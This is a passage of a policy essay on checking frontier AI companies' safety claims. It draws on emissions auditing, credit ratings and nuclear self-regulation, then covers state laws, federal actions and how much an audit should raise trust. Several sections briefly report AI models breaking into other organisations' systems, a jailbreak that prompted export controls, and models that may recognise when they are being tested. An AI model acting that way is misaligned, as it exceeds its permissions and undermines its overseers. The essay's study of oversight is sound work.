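| Old rules | 24,000 | −2,000 | Lying pleases the client |
| New rules, second year | 35,000 | 26,500 | Lying risks the auditor's place in the scheme |

Under the old rules, an honest auditor lost money on the job and probably lost the client too. Under the new rules, auditors could report honestly without losing money, but they could still make 8,500 rupees more per audit in the short run by lying. Honesty was more profitable only if an auditor expected lying to cost more than that in lost work later.

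The back-checks made this a serious possibility. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who makes ten visits has an 89% chance of facing at least one. Random assignment also mattered, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring the firm. Raising the fee alone would probably have achieved little, since auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings.

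Concern for their reputations did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest, because an auditor known for strictness would have lost business. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but plants kept buying them because they needed a report to satisfy the law, and a cheap false one was enough.

Credit ratings had the same weakness before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages paid an agency to rate it, and could go to another agency if it disliked the rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

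Falling house prices surprised many people who had no conflict of interest, so the downgrades alone don't prove that fees distorted the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to proving it. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. In the other, researchers compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and an agency that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

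Investors pay for the sustainability ratings that Berg and colleagues studied, so the rated companies can't shop for a lenient rater. The raters still disagree widely. Changing who pays can reduce bias, but it doesn't settle what raters should measure. AI safety grades mostly have this measurement problem, since the companies don't pay for them. Audits of AI companies can have both the measurement problem and bias from who pays.

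The companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors would choose their auditors much as Gujarat's plants did. Even METR, which takes no cash from AI companies, depends on them for access. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry.

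Their proposal for an "auditor of auditors" comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks. They would model it on the body created in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Under that reform, companies still paid their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives by law.

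### Shared reputation in chemicals and nuclear power

An industry can also try to police itself without outside graders or auditors. It has a reason to when the public can't tell one firm from another, because an accident at one then hurts them all. After a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, people became more suspicious of chemical plants everywhere. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 likewise made people more suspicious of nuclear power.

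Suppose an industry has ten firms, and one of them could prevent an accident by spending $10 million. The accident would cost that firm $6 million on average and each of its nine rivals $2 million in lost business and tighter rules. The firm won't spend $10 million to save itself $6 million. But the industry would save $24 million, so the rivals have good reason to make the firm spend the money.

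Shared reputation gives firms a reason to police each other, but also a reason to cheat. Each firm would like somebody else to enforce the rule, and a careless one can join the club, display its logo and benefit from the reputation that other members have earned.

The American chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that its trade association made a condition of membership from the late 1980s. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme by using the government's inventory of toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical firms over about a decade, adjusting for size and for what the plants made.

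Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other firms, and by some measures they improved more slowly. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join. During those years the association did not require outside inspections, and it had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes. Firms that choose to join a programme may differ from the rest in ways that statistics can't capture, so the study doesn't prove that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement. It is still good evidence that the programme did not make them improve faster.

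Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, in response to the Three Mile Island accident that year. Every company running a nuclear power plant in the United States joined. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. It rates the plant and shares the ratings with the heads of all the member companies, who can see which companies are letting the others down. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, is a history of the institute.

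Embarrassment did not always make companies fix safety problems. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left. INPO's advice became much harder to ignore once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant. Companies also had reason to listen because the industry's insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

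American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the regulator became stricter over the same period. The evidence that Responsible Care failed is therefore better than the evidence that INPO succeeded. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Both INPO and the regulator had inspected the plant regularly and missed the damage.

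INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential. Companies may speak more freely as a result, but people who live near a reactor can't find out how it scored. If INPO made plants safer, it did so without giving the public much evidence to base their trust on. Responsible Care had a public slogan but much less enforcement than INPO.

### What AI has in common with these industries

Frontier AI companies share a reputation to some extent. Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and an accident at either company could bring stricter rules for both. The leading companies are also few enough that their heads could all meet in person, as nuclear executives do.

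AI companies compete much harder with one another than nuclear operators did. In 1979 most American power companies had a monopoly in their own area, so one could teach another how to run a reactor without losing customers. An AI company that explains its methods to a rival's inspectors may help that rival catch up. It may also gain from a rival's accident if customers blame only the rival.

Researchers could judge other industries by measuring outcomes such as deaths after surgery or milligrams of soot, but they can't count AI catastrophes that haven't happened. The nuclear industry had a similar problem because meltdowns are rare, and it dealt with this partly by tracking emergency shutdowns and other lesser failures. AI companies could likewise count the times their models break out of a test environment or take unauthorised actions. The count would be useful only if someone examined every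 company equally closely, because otherwise the company that searched most carefully would look the worst.

Gujarat's auditors also had a settled standard for plant emissions, a limit of 150 milligrams, and a college could repeat a reading with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Some AI safety claims, such as that a safeguard resists a certain attack, are nearly as easy to recheck. A claim that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe is harder to recheck, so back-checks could catch a false test result much more easily than a bad argument.

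Repeated inspection is possible for AI companies but harder than for factories or reactors. A power plant changes slowly, so an inspector who returns after two years can see whether the staff fixed the problems found on the last visit. An AI company may have replaced its leading model several times by then. Inspectors can still track what changes more slowly, such as how the company handles warnings from its staff.

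The biggest difference between these industries and AI is what happens after a bad report. Gujarat's regulator could disconnect a plant's electricity, and the nuclear regulator could shut down a reactor. Insurers could put some pressure on AI companies. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points out that cyber insurers already charge less to companies with good security and refuse some with poor security. But it also says AI is hard to insure, because insurers can't easily see how a model might fail and a fault in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

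## How lawmakers and regulators respond

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, and within three years California, New York and the European Union had made much of that documentation mandatory. Lawmakers have been slower to require outside checks. In 2026, federal officials took their toughest actions under older laws, in response to incidents and security flaws rather than poor safety grades.

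### What California made compulsory

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and most of it took effect the following January. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety. Its strictest duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

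- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

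Under SB 53, the company must disclose whether outsiders tested the model, but it doesn't have to allow outside testing. It may redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken security, as long as it describes the kind of material it removed and why. METR wrote a similar notice about Anthropic's redactions, but under SB 53 the company writes the notice itself.

SB 53 makes a company's voluntary promise to follow its safety framework legally binding. In early 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by not following its own framework, so OpenAI's reading of the framework's wording mattered legally as well.

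The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who works at the campaign group Encode, called the new document weaker and complained that it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable aim for a company, but the law can hold Anthropic only to the commitments in the framework it publishes to comply with that law.

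Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, including for false or misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). For the smallest company subject to the strictest duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty probably deters companies less than the embarrassment of a lawsuit does.

The attorney general would also need to know that a statement was misleading, and the public text may contain no sign of this, as with Anthropic's "factor of 2".

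The public will learn less about safety incidents than the state does. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries, but McGuireWoods notes that these will be anonymous and combined. Residents therefore won't be able to tell from them which company to trust less, although a press release from Newsom's office, quoted by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), said SB 53 "builds public trust".

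### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

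Illinois went further on audits with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires yearly independent third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). As in Gujarat, the value of these audits will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors and whether anyone rechecks their work.

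The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to comply. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends its framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. It only has to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce risk. The regulator may therefore know much that the public doesn't. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, but makes exceptions if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

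The Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, a power that METR lacks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, so by December it had held them for only four months.

| Voluntary practice | Examples of rules that now require it |
|---|---|
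| Writing a safety framework | California; New York from 2027; the EU code |
| Reporting on each new model | California, to the public; the EU code, mainly to the regulator |
| Reporting serious incidents | California, usually within 15 days; New York, within 72 hours; the EU code, within 2 to 15 days |
| Letting outsiders check safety | Illinois, every year; the EU code, with exceptions |
| Stopping when the risk is too high | The EU code, by criteria the company sets; California, only if the company's own framework promises it |

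None of these rules requires a company to get a safety grade. The companies' retreat from their pledges to pause matters to lawmakers because, as the last row shows, a law that enforces what a company wrote down can't enforce a pledge the company has deleted.

### Where lawmakers got their ideas

The clearest evidence of influence is in the findings of *SB 53* (2025), where the California Legislature notes that major developers had already adopted published safety frameworks as good practice, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient. Legislators considered the practice useful and required the other companies to adopt it as well.

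A second documented source is the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote at Newsom's request. The law builds on its recommendations, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025). The report cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence that companies disclose too little, and one of the report's lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, helps run the index. This is the strongest example of a published score influencing a statute, though it did so through an expert report that legislators had other reasons to respect.

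Companies also influenced the law directly. In a public reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "played a key role" in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. He was defending Anthropic's record, so he had reason to emphasise its part. But Anthropic did publicly endorse the bill when few of its rivals wanted any such law.

States then drew on each other's laws. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, and Hochul said New York's law built on California's. Illinois used both as models, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling because many were "captive to special interests".

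The case that the AI Safety Index and METR's reviews influenced lawmakers is much weaker. California's legislature passed a bill with mandatory audits in 2024, more than a year before METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. Newsom vetoed that bill, and SB 53 left out mandatory audits, which the lawyers Silberman and Craig (2025) describe as one of the controversial parts of the earlier proposals. Illinois required annual audits nine months after METR's review. METR's example may have made audits look more practical, but legislators had already been considering them.

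When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, members of Congress asked for audit-like evidence to find out whether the government's judgment was sound. Two Democrats and two Republicans sent the department twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for its technical evaluations, the names of any outside evaluators, and an explanation of whether it had judged every company's models by the same standard. Their letter cited no safety grade, company risk report or METR review.

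### The models that Washington switched off

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

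According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before the directive, and none had found a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic understood that the government had acted because of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak.

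A senior official gave Fox Business a less flattering account, saying that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can respond badly even to a minor jailbreak. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders had little evidence to judge by.

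The department followed little procedure for a decision that affected hundreds of millions of users. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order first and said the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The reported conditions did not include an independent audit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls.

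The episode suggests that outside testing may not be enough to secure lasting official trust, since officials gave more weight to one report of a jailbreak than to thousands of hours of testing. But their response may also have reflected Anthropic's relationship with the administration. The company had quarrelled with the administration before, and later warned investors that it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. Officials were also concerned about OpenAI, which limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman complained that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

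Anthropic did not object to the government having this power, but wanted Congress to define it in law, with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Good audits would be more useful under such a law, because officials would have to weigh the evidence and explain their decision.

### The FTC asks for documents and testimony

In September the White House was still relying mainly on promises, and six companies signed its voluntary accord on controls and audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House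 was considering whether to make the accord binding.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed both companies in an investigation it began that summer. Curi's (2026) *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* reported that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

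A company's marketing materials matter because the FTC can act against deceptive practices. If the FTC also has the company's incident records, it can compare what the company told customers about safety with what its staff knew. A system card, though partly an engineering document, may become evidence if it was misleading and a customer relied on it.

The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic had warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. The agency said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them.

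A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day that the FTC sent its subpoenas, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Like the FTC, they relied on consumer protection law, which has applied to other products for decades. The investigations and the lawsuit show that officials no longer accept the companies' own assurances about safety, but none of them had established that a company broke the law.

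Consumer protection law is stronger against false claims than against silence, so a company that says little about safety gives investigators less to contradict. A subpoena can uncover what a company has not disclosed, but officials need some reason to send one. In this case the companies had given officials a reason by disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Who should do the checking

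In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a federal law that would replace some of this improvisation. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, as Anthropic has done with METR. The government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

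David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that a regulator or set of rules ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. The serious version of this complaint is that audits could burden small companies more than large ones. If an audit cost $5 million, it would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $20 million. Established companies in many industries have welcomed rules that their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

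Much of that problem goes away if the law covers only large companies, as SB 53's strictest duties do. The charge of regulatory capture also fits the waiting period less well than some other parts of the plan. A waiting period would slow the leading company and give its rivals time to catch up, so a company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for one unless it expected the rule to bind its rivals more tightly.

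Critics also objected to an earlier Anthropic proposal. In October someone leaked the bill, which Anthropic had drafted and shared with Congress. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger in some ways than the Frontier Act, a similar federal proposal, and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Such a bar would be in tension with Anthropic's statement in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

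Brundage and colleagues would leave most of the checking to private auditors. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Governments could also refuse to buy frontier AI from unaudited companies, which would require no new regulator. Private auditors can adapt faster than a government agency, but supervisors would have to catch any who go easy on their clients, as many auditors did in Gujarat.

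Others want the government to test the models itself. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers put advanced models through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. A government tester doesn't have to please the company, but it does answer to politicians, and the Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic suggests why a company might worry about that. When Amodei published his plan, Congress had passed neither this bill nor anything like what he proposed.

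Britain wants other countries to adopt checks too. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" that would commit governments to human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The Prime Minister's Office set out the idea in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and Burnham hopes to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. "Independent" could cover anything from a METR team invited in by a company to a state inspector with a warrant.

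### Whether disclosure delays regulation

Voluntary disclosure could delay laws by reassuring lawmakers, or speed them up by giving lawmakers something to copy. The evidence for the second effect is clearer. Three months after the first companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The White House said the order built on those commitments. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and California then enacted similar requirements, citing the companies' own frameworks.

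Lawmakers mostly copied what companies already did, such as publishing frameworks and system cards. Outside reviews were rarer, and no American state had a law mandating audits until 2026. This pattern fits the idea that disclosure gives lawmakers a template, but it also fits the idea that companies resist laws less when the burden is small. The two explanations are hard to separate because the practices companies adopt voluntarily are usually those that burden them little.

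Delay is harder to document, since legislators who hold off because they feel reassured rarely say so publicly. Newsom's 2024 veto is a weak example, because he mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The September 2026 accord is a better example, because the White House accepted promises of audits while it considered whether to require them, and companies had a good argument for waiting. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spoke at the signing about the need to build public confidence in the technology.

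Anthropic wrote to members of Congress that its models' attacks on real organisations were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It retracted the claim after its later assessment found misalignment. The letter did not stop the FTC from investigating, and there is no evidence that it delayed a bill. But a legislator who read only the letter would have greatly underestimated the problem.

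Officials responded faster to bad news than to any framework or grade. In October, after Anthropic used government systems in a way that officials called "fraudulent", a new federal task force announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them. California had adopted a 15-day reporting deadline only after a year of debate following Newsom's veto.

Disclosing incidents can expose a company to investigation. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the most about their models' intrusions, and they were the first two companies the FTC subpoenaed. xAI, which had skipped the AI Safety Index's survey, was not among the agency's confirmed targets in October. The FTC had good reason to start where it knew of incidents, and it said more demands would follow. But if it investigates only the companies that disclosed incidents, their rivals will have a reason not to look closely for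 their own.

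## What evidence would justify trusting industry-led safety work

Trust in a company is justified when it rests on evidence that would probably have looked different if the company had been unsafe. A favourable audit can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how often an unsafe company would also have received one.

### How far a report should change someone's mind

Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, turns this idea into a formula:

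Odds that a company is safe after a report = odds before the report × (chance of that report if the company is safe ÷ chance of that report if it is unsafe)

Odds compare the chance that the company is safe with the chance that it isn't, so a 50% chance of being safe means odds of 1 to 1, and a 90% chance means 9 to 1. "Safe" needs a definite meaning, such as keeping the risk of a particular disaster below a stated level for the next year.

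Suppose an observer thinks a company is 50% likely to be safe, and the company then passes an audit that 95% of safe companies and 60% of unsafe ones would pass. The odds that it is safe become 95 to 60, a probability of about 61%. If only 10% of unsafe companies would pass, the odds become 95 to 10, a probability of about 90%. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows what share of unsafe AI companies would pass a real audit.

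Two reasonable people can also read the same audit and disagree about whether to trust the company, because they began with different estimates of how likely it was to be safe. An observer who began at 20% would move to 28% after the lenient audit and 70% after the strict one.

A lenient auditor's criticism is stronger evidence than its approval. In the example, 5% of safe companies and 40% of unsafe ones would fail the lenient audit, so a failure would lower an observer's confidence that a company is safe from 50% to 11%. People who think METR is too friendly with Anthropic therefore have more reason to take its criticisms of the company seriously.

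### What good evidence needs

To justify trust, a company's claim has to be specific enough that someone could show it to be false. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) lists the kinds of promises AI developers make. One is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", which an auditor could check against the company's records. Another is to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests". Safe and unsafe companies are equally likely to promise that, so the promise isn't evidence that a company is safe.

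The auditor also needs access to the facts that would refute the claim, including facts the company has overlooked. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who had only interviewed staff during those months might have received sincere but false reassurance. In its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, but most of its evidence probably would not have revealed anything Anthropic had overlooked.

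A company that can choose and silence its auditors can keep trying until one approves. Suppose an unsafe company hires three auditors, each with an independent 10% chance of passing it, and publishes only the best result. It has a 27% chance of getting a clean report, so that report should raise an observer's confidence that the company is safe from 50% to 79%, rather than to the 90% a single audit would justify. Companies can also influence a report without suppressing it. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation before METR signed off on the final text. According to URIBurner, any of the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could have left the exercise without the public finding out.

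Even an independent auditor with full access needs a method that can detect the danger. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, hoping to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set a limit from these tests alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

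The consequences of failing an audit influence what a company does before the auditor arrives. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories faced the harshest penalties and cut their pollution most. If everyone knows in advance that a company that fails an audit must stop a release, rather than carry on as before, the company has good reason to prepare, and observers have more reason to trust its safety work even before they see the result.

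Repeating an audit can make the evidence much stronger. Passing two strict audits with independent errors would raise an observer's confidence in a company from 50% to about 99%. A second auditor who uses the first one's methods and documents would add far less, because both would miss the same problems. Auditors also have to return because companies change. In its June progress report, METR (2026) described regular assessments of a whole company as "much more promising" for misalignment than checking a single model at its public release.

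### Claims that outsiders can check

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* introduced the idea of *verifiable claims* in AI. Brundage and colleagues define these as falsifiable statements that people can judge using evidence and arguments. They point out that passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind it, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

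The paper proposes ways to build something similar for AI. Companies could keep detailed records of how they developed a system, pay outsiders who find flaws, and measure exactly how much computing power a project used. These checks are meant to help people's confidence match the evidence. Without them, according to the paper, people may drift towards "blind trust or blind rejection".

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives an example of a precise, verifiable claim. It describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. Without such proof, customers can't reliably tell whether someone has secretly substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic suggests these proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

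*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead of the proofs at 70 to 95 times. A customer could still check a sample of answers. If a provider had swapped the model for a tenth of its answers, and the customer afterwards demanded proofs of 30 answers chosen at random, the chance of catching the provider would be about 96%.

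But FlashProve can only establish which model answered, not whether that model is safe. Companies can prove narrow claims like this much more easily than the broad ones people care about most. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, and wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, working more like scientists than inspectors. The 2020 paper also concedes that outsiders can't verify every important claim, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align companies' incentives with the public interest.

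### Actions that cost the company something

A *costly signal* is an action that a company would not take unless it meant what it said. Expense alone isn't enough, because a company that cared only about profit or its image might have spent as much for other reasons.

In October 2026 Dario Amodei argued that Anthropic had sent plenty of these signals in the previous year. His list, which Mowshowitz summarised, included very strict biological safeguards, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, support for export controls, and a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He was answering Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose list of contrary signals included deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing custom chips, and the abandoned commitment to slow down or stop alone.

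Mowshowitz accepted that the items on Amodei's list had large downsides for Anthropic, but thought that other considerations had compelled it to act in several cases. The biological safeguards are probably the best evidence on the list. They turn away some paying customers, and a company that cared only about its image could have settled for a looser filter. Supporting export controls is weaker evidence because the controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals.

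Calvin's items also differ in strength. The chips and computing deals are weak evidence about safety, because a careful company at the frontier would want them as much as a careless one. Amodei called them ordinary business. The abandoned commitment is stronger evidence, because a company that meant it would have been less likely to drop it.

Amodei noted that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for every item on his list. Each plausible motive weakens the evidence of sincerity, because it makes an insincere company more likely to have done the same thing. A longer list is harder to explain away, but one chosen by the company's own chief executive will leave out the occasions when the company chose not to make such sacrifices.

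### Written arguments that critics can attack

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence often set out their reasoning in an *assurance case*. They state a main claim, such as "this power plant is safe", break it into smaller claims, and link each one to evidence. Regulators in some industries withhold a safety certificate until the argument satisfies them.

The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure, with eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour without being noticed. Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. A critic can dispute one of the four without disputing the whole report. Anthropic also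 lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

An argument that depends on many claims can be weaker than it looks. If all eight claims in Anthropic's argument had to be true, and each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the conclusion would have only a 66% chance of holding. The argument is stronger than that because some claims serve as fallbacks for others. For example, even if a model is misaligned, its safeguards may well prevent a catastrophe. But there is no obvious fallback for the claim that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

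The report also includes things that a company trying only to look good would have left out. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights sections on training a model directly on misaligned behaviour and on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The report moderately improved Mowshowitz's opinion of the company, provided that it had not silently omitted something worse. Critics who see only the published report can't rule that out, so someone with access to the company's files has to check for omissions.

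### What a grade, a system card, an audit and a delay are worth

The table applies the formula to evidence that companies and their critics often cite. The chances in it are rough guesses because nobody has measured them, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

| Evidence | Chance if the company is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Ratio | An observer at 50% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
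| A C+ safety grade | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| A reassuring voluntary system card | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 53% |
| A favourable audit with important evidence redacted | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| Delaying a model that also works badly | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Delaying a model that customers would love | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% |

Anthropic's C+ safety grade deserves some weight because raters using different methods also place the company near the top, but an unsafe company with good documentation could earn the same grade.

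A voluntary system card should barely change anyone's confidence in a company, because a careless company would publish a reassuring card too, and might sincerely believe it if its tests were too weak to find the problem. The lack of a reassuring card would be more informative. On the table's figures, it would lower an observer's confidence in the company from 50% to 25%. A card is more persuasive if it includes results that outsiders can reproduce.

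The value of a redacted audit depends on what the company removed. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers can give the report nearly as much weight as an unredacted one. In METR's November study of Anthropic, however, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The table's figures suit reassuring conclusions from audits redacted that heavily. METR's less welcome finding, that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, deserves more weight because the company had no obvious wish to see it published.

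A delay is strong evidence that a company cares about safety only if a company with little concern for it would have gone ahead. Two of OpenAI's delays are modest evidence because GPT-6.1 Astra was a poor product anyway, and the August slowdown followed the Hugging Face intrusion, when even a careless company would have wanted to look careful. Anthropic's delay of Mythos may be stronger evidence, but outsiders can't easily tell how much reasons other than safety contributed.

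Multiplying all these ratios together would overstate the case for trust, because the evidence overlaps. Graders read the system card, for example, so a company that writes a misleading one may gain twice from the same document. Multiplying the ratios for a C+, a system card, a redacted audit and the delay of a flawed model would take an observer from 50% to about 83%, which is too high.

### When the auditor might miss the danger

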